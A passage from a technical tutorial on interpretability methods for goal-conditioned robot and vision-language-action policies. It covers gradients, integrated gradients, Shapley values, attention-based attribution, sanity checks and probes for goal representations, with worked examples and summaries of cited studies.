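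All of this requires an expert whose action is known for every goal in every state tested. In a small grid, a search algorithm can provide these actions. For a robot, the experimenter would have to collect demonstrations of several tasks from the same state, which ordinary datasets rarely contain. The choice of expert also matters when a goal has several good solutions. If two routes are equally short and the expert always goes left, a policy that goes right will have a large KL divergence from the expert even though it reaches every goal. Dividing the expert's probability among all the best actions reduces this divergence, but a policy that always picks the same best action will still differ from the expert.

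## Gradients and attribution to goal tokens

Mutual information compares a policy's actions under several whole goals. Gradients take less computation, since one backward pass through a neural network shows how much the action would change if the goal changed very slightly. *Attribution* methods divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input, so an experimenter can compare the influence of an instruction's words with each other or with that of the image. Neither approach requires an expert policy or a second task. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes around one goal, and attribution results can vary with how the experimenter sets up the method.

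### The goal Jacobian

Suppose that the goal is a vector and that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s,g) and fixed variance σ². The *goal Jacobian* is the matrix of partial derivatives

J_g = ∂μ(s,g)/∂g,

with a row for each component of the action and a column for each component of the goal. The state Jacobian J_s contains the derivatives with respect to the state. The goal's share of the total input gradient is

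‖J_g‖₁ / (‖J_g‖₁ + ‖J_s‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries.

For example, suppose an agent at position x on a line moves toward its goal g with mean velocity μ = g − x. Then J_g is 1, J_s is −1 and the goal share is 50%. The agent tracks its goal perfectly, but the share is no higher because its velocity also depends on its position. If the experimenter switches the goal from meters to centimeters and leaves the position in meters, J_g falls to 0.01 and the share to 1%. A goal share therefore means little unless goals and states have comparable units. Zhou and colleagues, who used this measure, avoid the problem because each of their goals is a state.

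For Gaussian policies, the Jacobian is also related to Fisher information, which measures how quickly a distribution changes as a parameter changes. With the goal as the parameter, the Fisher information matrix is J_gᵀJ_g/σ². Its trace is the sum of the squared entries of J_g, divided by σ². If the goal changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions is about

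½ δᵀ(J_gᵀJ_g/σ²)δ.

For the agent on the line, moving the goal by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats if σ is 0.5, and 2 nats if σ is 0.05. The Jacobian is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the change in the action is large compared with the policy's randomness.

If one-dimensional goals vary around g with a small variance τ², the mutual information between actions and goals is approximately J_g²τ²/(2σ²) nats. It therefore depends on the spread of the goals and the noise in the actions as well as on the Jacobian. The approximation fails when goals are far enough apart for the slope to change between them. Zhou and colleagues use the Jacobian only as a local probe and warn that it does not estimate I(A;G|S).

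### Training on distant goals

As the previous section described, Zhou and colleagues found that training on distant relabeled goals makes imitation policies much worse at reaching nearby ones. Ordinary benchmarks can't isolate this effect, because distant test goals are harder to reach and a policy usually has to train on distant goals to be tested on them. Their planner avoids this problem by always giving the policy a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, so the task and the distance to the subgoals stay the same while the training goals vary.

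They varied the training goals by giving more weight to distant states, raising the maximum distance, or replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the goals with unrelated states. They then measured the goal share at 1,024 random state-goal pairs for each distance. As the training goals grew more distant, the share fell at every distance tested, including the shortest. Unrelated goals had a similar effect. The share fell for both imitation and reinforcement learning, but it fell much further for imitation.

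A bound that they prove helps explain the difference. Let β(a|s) be the average behavior in the dataset, ignoring goals, and let π* be the policy that training aims for. Then

E[TV(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ_Q²]/(8α²) + I(A;G|S).

TV is total variation, Δ_Q is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values of the available actions, and α sets how weakly training responds to those values. Imitation learning has only the information term, so a policy trained on uninformative goals must end up close to goal-blind behavior. Reinforcement learning also has the value term. This term shrinks with distance too, because discounting makes the values of different first actions more similar, but it can preserve some dependence on the goal once the goal is no longer informative.

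Zhou and colleagues tested whether sensitivity affects performance by training policies for distant goals to match the state Jacobian of a teacher trained only on nearby goals. Success rose from 4% to 30% on tasks with three cubes and from 40% to 57% on tasks with two. When the robot had to move one cube and ignore two others, success rose from 18% to 74%. Penalizing large state Jacobians raised it to 24% at most. The goal Jacobian also grew, although the training did not target it. This is good evidence that the pattern of sensitivity matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity to the goal. The teacher's Jacobian also contains information about which cube is relevant at each stage, which would help a policy even if its use of the goal stayed the same.

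A small goal Jacobian is sometimes correct, such as for a cube's target before the robot has grasped the cube. But Zhou and colleagues fault policies for being insensitive to goals only a few steps away.

### Saturation

A small goal gradient can also come from a policy that obeys its goal very firmly. At the fork, let g be 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and suppose the policy turns right with probability

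π(right) = σ(kg), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

σ is the logistic function, and k sets how reliably the policy follows the goal. The slope of σ(kg) with respect to the goal g is kσ(kg)(1 − σ(kg)). The table gives the results for the goal "right", along with the action-goal information computed for two equally likely goals.

| k | Probability of turning right | Slope at g = 1 | Action-goal information (bits) |
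|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.0005 | 0.999 |

The policy with k = 10 follows its goal almost perfectly, but its gradient is over 400 times smaller than that of the policy with k = 1, which fails to follow its goal in more than a quarter of trials. Judged by gradients, the k = 10 policy looks much like the k = 0 policy, which ignores its goal. With k = 10, the probability of the chosen action is already so close to 1 that a slight change in the goal has almost no effect on it, although changing the goal to "left" would reverse the action.

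Fisher information, which in this example is k²σ(kg)(1 − σ(kg)), also puts the policies in the wrong order, at 0.0045 for k = 10 and 0.197 for k = 1. The log-odds of turning right equal kg, so differentiating them gives slopes of 10 and 1, which are in the correct order. But units inside a network can saturate too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

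The imitation policies in Zhou and colleagues' experiment performed poorly on nearby subgoals, so the falling goal shares probably don't mean that the policies followed their goals more firmly. Without such a behavioral result, a small gradient is ambiguous.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

*Occlusion* replaces the tiny change with a large one:

1. Run the policy on the full input x and record an output F(x), such as the probability of the action it chose.
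2. Mask or delete one part of the input, such as a word or an image patch.
3. Run the policy again. The part's score is F(x) minus the new output.

Applying this method to the whole instruction is the same as removing the goal and measuring the effect on a single action. It has the same weakness as goal removal, which is that the output may change because the altered input is unfamiliar.

Occlusion can also miss information that the input contains twice. Suppose an agent turns right if either the goal or the lamp indicates "right", and both do. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, handles this case by adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each part contributes. The goal contributes 1 if it comes before the lamp and 0 if it comes after, so each receives ½. With n parts there are n! orders, so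 in practice experimenters sample some of them.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to deal with saturation while still using gradients. The procedure compares the input x with a *baseline* x′, which stands for the absence of whatever the experimenter wants to explain:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image or a zero vector in place of each word.
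2. Move from the baseline to the input in a straight line, in many small steps.
3. Calculate the gradient of F at each step and average the results.
4. Multiply each component of the average by the amount that component changed.

As a formula, the attribution to component i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A word enters the network as a vector of numbers, so its score is the sum of the attributions to that vector's components. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. If the computed values don't, the experimenter has probably used too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues typically needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

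The path matters at the fork because it passes through the region where the policy is undecided and its slope is steep. With F as the probability of turning right and the goal "right", the attributions are:

| k | Baseline g′ = 0 | Baseline g′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

With either baseline, the firm follower scores higher than the weak one, and the opposite policy scores below zero. The sizes of the scores differ by a factor of two because a baseline of −1 compares "right" with "left", while a baseline of 0 compares "right" with a goal halfway between them, which never appeared in training. If the baseline were the stated goal, every policy would score 0.

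The choice of baseline matters for instructions too. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a vision-language model with a baseline that keeps the prompt's template, replaces the user's text with padding tokens and turns the image black. With such a baseline, attributions on a VLA would measure the effect of having this instruction rather than none. Measuring the effect of naming the mustard instead of the tape requires a baseline instruction that names the tape.

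Completeness implies that if the baseline differs from the input only in the goal, the attributions to the goal tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′). This total is the effect of a goal swap on the predicted action, and an experimenter can find it by running the network twice, without calculating a gradient. Integrated gradients only add how that total is divided among the tokens.

When the goal and the scene both differ from the baseline, how much credit each gets depends on the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value along the path, whereas Shapley values give ½ to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients follow uniquely from a set of reasonable axioms. *Four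 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim, and it supplies corrected sets of axioms. Even when such axioms single out a method, the experimenter still has to choose the baseline.

### Attention and relevance propagation

Most VLAs are transformers, in which each token's representation receives a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. The attention weights show how much of each vector the token takes in, but not how large the vector is. An *attention-weighted value norm* includes both. For a token that helps produce the action, the calculation multiplies each source token's vector by its attention weight, adds the results over attention heads and layers, and takes the length of the sum. Dividing this length by the total over all source tokens gives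 the source token's share. If an instruction token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and an image token has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.2, so the image token has 69% of the total despite receiving a tenth of the attention. Jiang and colleagues use a measure of this kind to estimate the instruction's share in two VLAs.

However, lengths do not reflect direction. Suppose two image tokens contribute 3 and −3 along the same axis and an instruction token contributes 1. The image contributions cancel, so the instruction token accounts for the entire net change, but its share of the total length is only 1/7.

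*Relevance propagation* instead assigns the output score to the last layer and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, usually in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, back to the input tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every input may receive different attributions because they are built differently. Gradients avoid this problem, and attribution patching uses them to estimate the effects of changing a network's internal activations.

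### Attribution in robot policies

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) adapted relevance propagation to VLAs that produce actions by gradually removing noise. The method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive products, and combines them over heads, layers and all 32 denoising steps. When the robot had to rotate a faucet clockwise, the most relevant word was "faucet" at the start and "clockwise" afterward.

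The relevance scores do not show how much the instruction mattered, because the method normalizes them separately for the image and the words. The words' scores always add up to 100%, even in a policy that ignores language. In one LIBERO-Goal episode with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the most relevant word at the start was "bowl", while most of the visual relevance was on a bottle.

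An attribution is *faithful* if it identifies inputs the policy relies on. To test this, experimenters mask the highest-ranked parts of the input and see whether performance falls. They can also keep only those parts and see whether performance holds up. Agrawal and colleagues did this with image patches over whole episodes. The table gives success rates in percent when patches are chosen at random, by early-layer attention weights, or by GRAF-VLA.

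| Benchmark and test | Random | Attention | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% masked | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 10% kept | 7.0 | 11.8 | 22.2 |
| LIBERO, top 10% masked | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |

Masking a random 10% of patches does much less harm than masking the top-ranked 10%, so the strangeness of a masked image can't be the only cause of the damage. GRAF-VLA is clearly better than attention on Meta-World but not on LIBERO, even though Agrawal and colleagues tuned their method on tests of this kind and left the attention method at its published settings. They didn't mask or restore any words, so they haven't tested whether the scores for "faucet" and "clockwise" are faithful.

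In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) included language in their tests and measured success instead of single actions. They divided a successful OpenVLA-OFT episode into phases at points where the robot's movements changed, and treated each combination of a phase and an input (the main camera, the wrist camera, the joint state or the instruction) as one part. They then reran the episode with some parts replaced, using an empty string for the instruction, and estimated Shapley values from 128 random orderings of the parts. An episode with five phases has 20 parts and requires 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs.

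On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction contributed most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and joint state mattered more later. This fits the evidence that instructions have less effect once the images reveal the task. In 25 of the 30 tasks from three suites, the most important input changed between phases, so a single figure for the whole episode would have hidden these changes.

Kim and Park compared their ranking with one based on how much each replacement changed the robot's immediate action. Removing the top-ranked parts gave a deletion score of 0.810 for their method, 0.670 for immediate action changes and 0.278 for a random ranking, where higher means a greater loss of success. Restoring only the top-ranked parts gave insertion scores of 0.104, 0.030 and 0.005, which are low because a few parts are seldom enough to complete a task. Gradient-based rankings may also be less accurate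 than Kim and Park's, since a gradient measures an immediate change in the action too.

They also found redundancy that occlusion misses. In new runs on 38 pairs of parts that had initially looked redundant, the later part added 6.6 percentage points less to success when the earlier one was present. The rankings were fairly stable when gray, blurred or noisy images replaced an average image, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.82. But they always replaced the instruction with an empty string, so this check provides little evidence about how the choice of language baseline affects the rankings.

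*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that follow written directions through buildings. It adapts an occlusion score that *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced to measure how image regions affect robot actions. The experimenters delete one, three or five words and measure how far the predicted path moves and turns. A word's score is the average change over the deletions that included it.

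People marked the part of each instruction that mattered for the next move. The highest-scoring word fell within that part in 51% of cases for the model CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA. These figures need to be compared with the marked part's share of the instruction, which is how often a random word would fall there. Of the 15 highest-scoring words, which cover much more of a typical instruction, 38% fell within the marked part for CorrectNav and 29% for NaVILA.

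For AwareVLN, 48% of the samples scored zero, meaning that deleting words did not change the predicted moves. Makowski and colleagues think the model filled in the missing words from context. It may instead have ignored those words, or the deletions may have altered its probabilities without changing the most likely move, since the models choose among only four moves. To make guessing harder, the researchers replaced words with their antonyms, starting from the beginning of the instruction. The later moves of CorrectNav and DualVLN did not change until the replacements reached later parts of the text, which suggests that these models use different parts of the instruction as they advance. This test is close to a goal swap, but it measures only whether the predicted path changed, not whether it changed to fit the antonym.

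Makowski and colleagues also compared their occlusion score with integrated gradients on images. For CorrectNav, 66% of the top 1% of pixels ranked by occlusion lay in regions that people had marked as relevant, compared with 52% of those ranked by integrated gradients. For NaVILA, the figures were 48% and 47%. However, agreement with people is a doubtful test of faithfulness, because if a policy relies on an irrelevant cue, a faithful attribution should highlight that cue even though people would not mark it as relevant.

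There was no apparent link between sensitivity and success across the four models, though so few models could hardly establish one. Blurring stored images changed AwareVLN's predicted moves relatively little, but blurring 90% of them cut its success from 58% to 16%. CorrectNav's moves changed more, yet its success fell only from 56% to 36%.

### Can an attribution be trusted?

Some attribution maps look convincing whether or not the network has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained image classifiers with maps from the same networks with randomized weights, and with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. With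 integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird in the image remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. Both kinds of check would be useful for goal tokens. An experimenter could measure the instruction's share in a network with random weights to see how much of it comes from the architecture. They could also train one policy to follow the goal and another to follow the lamp, then see whether the method tells them apart.

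*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more fundamental objection to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, satisfy both properties. The paper proves that for model classes as flexible as neural networks, no test based on such an attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes near the current input.

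An integrated gradient can be zero even when a policy depends on its goal. Suppose a policy with a single input, the goal g, turns right with probability g². With g = 1 and a baseline of −1, the integrated gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, but the slope at g = 1 is 2, and a goal of 0 would make the policy turn left. By completeness, the score equals the difference between the outputs at the two endpoints, so it can't describe what happens at other goal values. For sufficiently small changes to the goal, the plain gradient reliably predicts how the policy's behavior changes.

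A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave this way in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked attributions against the effects of changing the inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant inputs changed, which for a stated goal means swapping the goal.

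Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking puts every pair in order. When two inputs nearly always agree, as the goal and the lamp do in the training episodes, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking that stays the same for all of these models must be wrong about some of them. The theorem matters most to someone asking which input is important in general. An experimenter studying one trained policy can give up stability, because two training runs may produce policies that do rely on different inputs.

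### Comparing instructions with images

A VLA receives far more image tokens than instruction tokens. The model that Agrawal and colleagues tested uses 256 tokens for each camera view, so with two views a ten-token instruction makes up less than 2% of the image and instruction tokens. If the instruction receives 10% of the total attribution, its share is small, but its tokens average nearly six times the attribution of image tokens. Both figures are correct, so a report should specify whether it gives total or per-token attribution.

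Taking absolute values makes the imbalance worse. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* calculates each input type's share by summing the absolute attributions of its tokens. If 500 image tokens have random scores of 0.001 or −0.001, their signed total is about zero, but their absolute total is 0.5, equal to that of a single instruction token with that score. A similar problem can arise in training, as in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which describes a network that learns to predict Shapley values for tokens. The direction of its error is measured separately for images and text because image tokens would dominate a joint measure.

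*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing attribution methods tend to rank image tokens too low when they score images and text together, even though image tokens are numerous. In one example, a vision-language model correctly counted two dogs, but two attribution methods put no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters and punctuation.

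Their solution is to set the totals for image and text by experiment. They mask the image, the text and then both, and record how much the log-probability of the model's response falls each time. If the drops are D_I, D_T and D_IT, the image's Shapley value is

φ_I = ½(D_I + D_IT − D_T).

The text's value has the same form, with D_I and D_T exchanged. For instance, drops of 3, 5 and 6 give the image 2 and the text 4, so the image receives a third of the total. Together with a method for tracing influence through the model's written reasoning, this improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and lowered the deletion score, where lower is better, by 18.0%. Attribution now only ranks the tokens within each type, while the comparison between image and text uses masking and so depends on how a masked input affects the model.

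### What a large share means

A faithful attribution can give the goal tokens a large share even if the policy did not use their meaning. SmolVLA failed completely on LIBERO-Object without a familiar sentence, so measuring attribution by deletion would give the sentence a very high score whether the network used the object's name or only needed text of the usual kind. The opposite policy also scores the same as the follower if F is the probability of whatever action the policy chose, or if the experimenter takes absolute values.

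A moderate share is no easier to interpret. Suppose a policy at the fork responds to both the goal g and the lamp c, each of which is 1 for right and −1 for left:

π(right) = σ(ag + bc).

When the goal and the lamp both indicate "right", and both indicate "left" in the baseline, integrated gradients divide the credit between them in the ratio a to b. The last column shows how often the policy follows its goal when the lamp indicates the opposite direction.

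| a | b | Goal's share (%) | Obeys the goal in a conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 40 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 8 | 60 | 98 |

A policy whose goal receives 40% of the attribution almost always follows the lamp, and one whose goal receives 60% almost always follows the goal. These shares don't match how often each policy follows its goal because the baseline changes the goal and the lamp together, as they usually changed in training. If the baseline changes only the goal, the goal's attribution in the first row is 1 − 0.98, or 0.02, which equals the rate at which that policy follows the goal when the two conflict.

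## Probing for goal representations

Probing tests whether a network encodes its goal. A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict the goal from the network's activations while the policy's weights stay fixed. A successful probe shows that a layer contains information that predicts the goal, but that information may be about a correlated cue instead of the goal itself.

### How to build a probe

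The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy with many different goals and record its activations h at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each recording with the goal the policy had at the time.
3. Train a reader on some of the episodes. A linear probe predicts the goal with softmax(Ah + b), where training sets the matrix A and the vector b. A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining episodes.

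The split should assign whole episodes, not individual frames, to the training or test set. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a probe that had memorized a training frame would also get the next frame right if it were in the test set.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, such as guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten equally common goals. A stricter baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the goal that the input lacked. The probe measures whether that information is in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

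### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task itself rather than reveal what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They tested this with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They also built a *control task*, which gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorize them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

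| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the largest one can memorize random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

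Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorize.

Accuracy on a control task may depend on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize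 each word's tag. Low selectivity is a reason for caution about a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the layer lacks the property.

Goal probes need a different control. If a policy has ten instructions and the experimenter renames them at random, the control is the same task with different names, and selectivity is 0 even if the network encodes the goal perfectly. A better control destroys the information about the goal and leaves everything else in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat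 this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a success above a failure.

The equivalent for a goal probe is to shuffle the goals among episodes that share a scene. At the fork, this means shuffling separately among rooms with the left lamp lit and those with the right lamp lit. In the training episodes, 95% of the shuffled goals still match the lamp, so a control probe can score 95% by reading the lamp. On the real labels, a probe that reads the goal scores 100%, for a selectivity of 5 points, while one that reads the lamp scores 95%, for a selectivity of 0. On LIBERO-Object, each scene has only one goal, so shuffling changes nothing and every probe correctly gets a selectivity of 0, since such data cannot distinguish a probe that reads the goal from one that reads the scene.

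### What a goal probe may be reading

If an instruction contains the word "mustard", a probe at that token can identify the goal from the word itself. Probing the token that produces the action is a stricter test because the network must have carried the information there. Even then, the policy may not act on that information, as Jiang and colleagues found.

A probe may also identify the task from the scene rather than from the instruction. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with features from a VLA's visual encoder, which they extracted without any language input. They trained a linear classifier on about 500 examples from the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, mixing two cameras and different moments in the episodes. On about 100 further examples, it identified the task with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A similar score on a layer that combines images and language would therefore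 not be strong evidence that the layer encodes the instruction, because the image alone could account for it.

Even when the starting scene does not reveal the instruction, the policy's actions can soon make it detectable from the visual features. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded two trajectories in the same scene that began identically and diverged because the instructions differed. A linear probe on the visual features could not reliably distinguish the trajectories before the robot grasped anything. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the robot had made contact and begun to move objects.

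Pooling all the frames hides this change. Suppose ten goals share a scene, and the images in a 100-step episode reveal the goal only after the first 40 steps. A probe on purely visual features would then score 10% on the early frames and 100% on the late ones, or 64% overall. A reader might mistake the 64% for evidence that the network partly encodes its instruction. Reporting accuracy at each time step avoids this.

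### Crossing the goal with the cue

The experimenter can fix both problems by *crossing* the goal with the scene, so that every goal occurs equally often with every cue and the scene no longer predicts the label. This requires no new episodes, because the experimenter can run the network on each recorded frame, including late ones, once for each achievable goal.

Both the training data and the test data need crossing. To see why, suppose that a layer at the fork encodes the lamp c strongly and the goal g weakly, as h = (c, 0.1g), where each variable is 1 for right and −1 for left. The second number alone identifies the goal perfectly. A common way to fit a linear probe is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. It minimizes

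E[(g − w₁c − 0.1w₂g)²] + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

With λ = 0.01, the probe's output depends on the lamp and the goal as follows:

| Data used to train the probe | Output | Accuracy in training episodes (%) | Accuracy when lamp and goal conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and goal agree in 95% | 0.74c + 0.17g | 95 | 0 |
| Lamp and goal crossed | 0.50g | 100 | 100 |

A probe trained on the original episodes reads the lamp, because the lamp predicts the goal so well that amplifying the weak goal signal would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The probe's 95% accuracy would be the same if the network had never received a goal. Testing the probe on conflicts shows this, but the experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the layer does not encode the goal. Training on crossed data produces a probe that reads the goal.

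### Swapping the goal under a fixed probe

An experimenter can also run a goal swap on a trained probe by keeping the probe and the images fixed, changing the instruction, and checking whether the probe's output changes as it should. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, with probes that predict success instead of the goal's identity. Their target is 0 throughout a failed episode. In a successful episode of T steps, the target at step t is 0.99^(T−1−t), which rises toward 1 as the end approaches.

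The study used 311,719 frames from 1,400 LIBERO-Goal episodes. The best features from π0.5 explained 74% of the variance in the target for new demonstrations of familiar tasks and 55% for unseen tasks. Random projections explained 56% and 39%, so much of the target was predictable without learned features. To rule out shortcuts, the study compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% with shuffled labels.

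That test rules out task identity and elapsed time as explanations. But both frames in a pair have the same instruction, so it doesn't show whether the probe's score depends on the instruction. For this, they replaced the instruction and left the image alone:

| Features | Pairs | Mean score, original minus swapped | Original goal scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, no language | 14,080 | 0 | 0 |
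| Final language-model layer, first probe | 14,080 | +0.12 | 53.7 |
| Final language-model layer, second probe | 5,280 | −0.08 | 45.5 |
| Language-model layer 8 | 7,040 | −0.02 | 37.1 |

The values in the first row are zero, so any change in the other rows came through the language input. In those rows, the features and scores both changed, but not consistently toward the correct goal. The frames came from attempts at the original task, so a probe that estimated success at the *stated* goal should usually have scored the original goal higher, at least in successful episodes.

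The results for individual tasks suggest that the first probe added a roughly fixed amount to the score for each instruction, whatever the image showed. The original goal scored higher in 91% of pairs when the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, but in only 9% when it was to open the top drawer. Suppose the score is u(s) + v(g), where u depends only on the image and v only on the instruction. The score for the original goal g minus the score for a replacement g′ is then v(g) − v(g′), which is positive for some goals, negative for others and zero on average if every goal replaces every other equally often. The differences were also implausibly large, averaging −1.4 for the top drawer, although the target always lies between 0 and 1.

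This probe is sensitive to the goal but doesn't track it. The layer may still contain the information. Each image in the original data came with its own instruction, so training didn't teach the probe how to combine the two.

### From decodable to steerable

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three claims that people often run together when they write that a network "represents" something:

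- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe predicts the property on new data from the training distribution. A correlated cue is enough for this.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when the experimenter changes the inputs that should determine the property, for example by naming a different object.
- **Steerability.** Editing the activations along the probe's direction changes the policy's actions in the way that a real change of input would.

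They applied these definitions to *task progress*, the fraction of an episode that remains, in a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the VLABench simulator. A linear probe on an early layer explained 95% of the variance, and more flexible probes far outperformed a control with all the labels shuffled. The probe was excellent by these standards, but its output hardly changed when they replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same images. It was evidently decoding progress from the images, regardless of the robot's instructed task.

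Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe on a deeper layer and included swapped instructions in its training data, labeled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary episodes. They describe progress as strongly decodable on this basis, but the result doesn't meet their own definition because the probe was trained on swaps. Since every swap had the same label, the probe could also succeed by detecting that the instruction and the images didn't match, without estimating progress on the newly named task. A harder test would pair an image of a half-finished task with the instruction for that task, after training the probe only on other tasks.

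To test steerability, they shifted the activations z along the probe's weights w:

z̃ = z + (ζ′ − ζ)w/‖w‖².

The probe's output is w·z + b, so this edit changes it from ζ to exactly ζ′. The edit did not steer the policy, although only one layer and one size of edit were tried. Changing the fruit named in the instruction did not steer the policy either, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in 10 out of 10 episodes. A probe could therefore detect a changed instruction from a layer of this policy even though the robot did not act on the change.

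Their definition of steerability needs an extra condition when the property being edited is the stated goal. Steerability is how close the edited policy's actions are to those the policy would take under the new instruction. If a policy ignores its instruction, those actions are the same as before, so an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. The experimenter should first confirm that the real instruction changes the actions, and then measure how much of that change the edit reproduces.

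### Maps and plans in a grid-world agent

Arghal and colleagues used probes to investigate why GPT-OSS-20B sometimes took wrong turns in their grid world. They recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, and again after it finished. These tokens belong to the chat format and contain no part of the map, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from elsewhere in the text. Each probe took an activation and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid.

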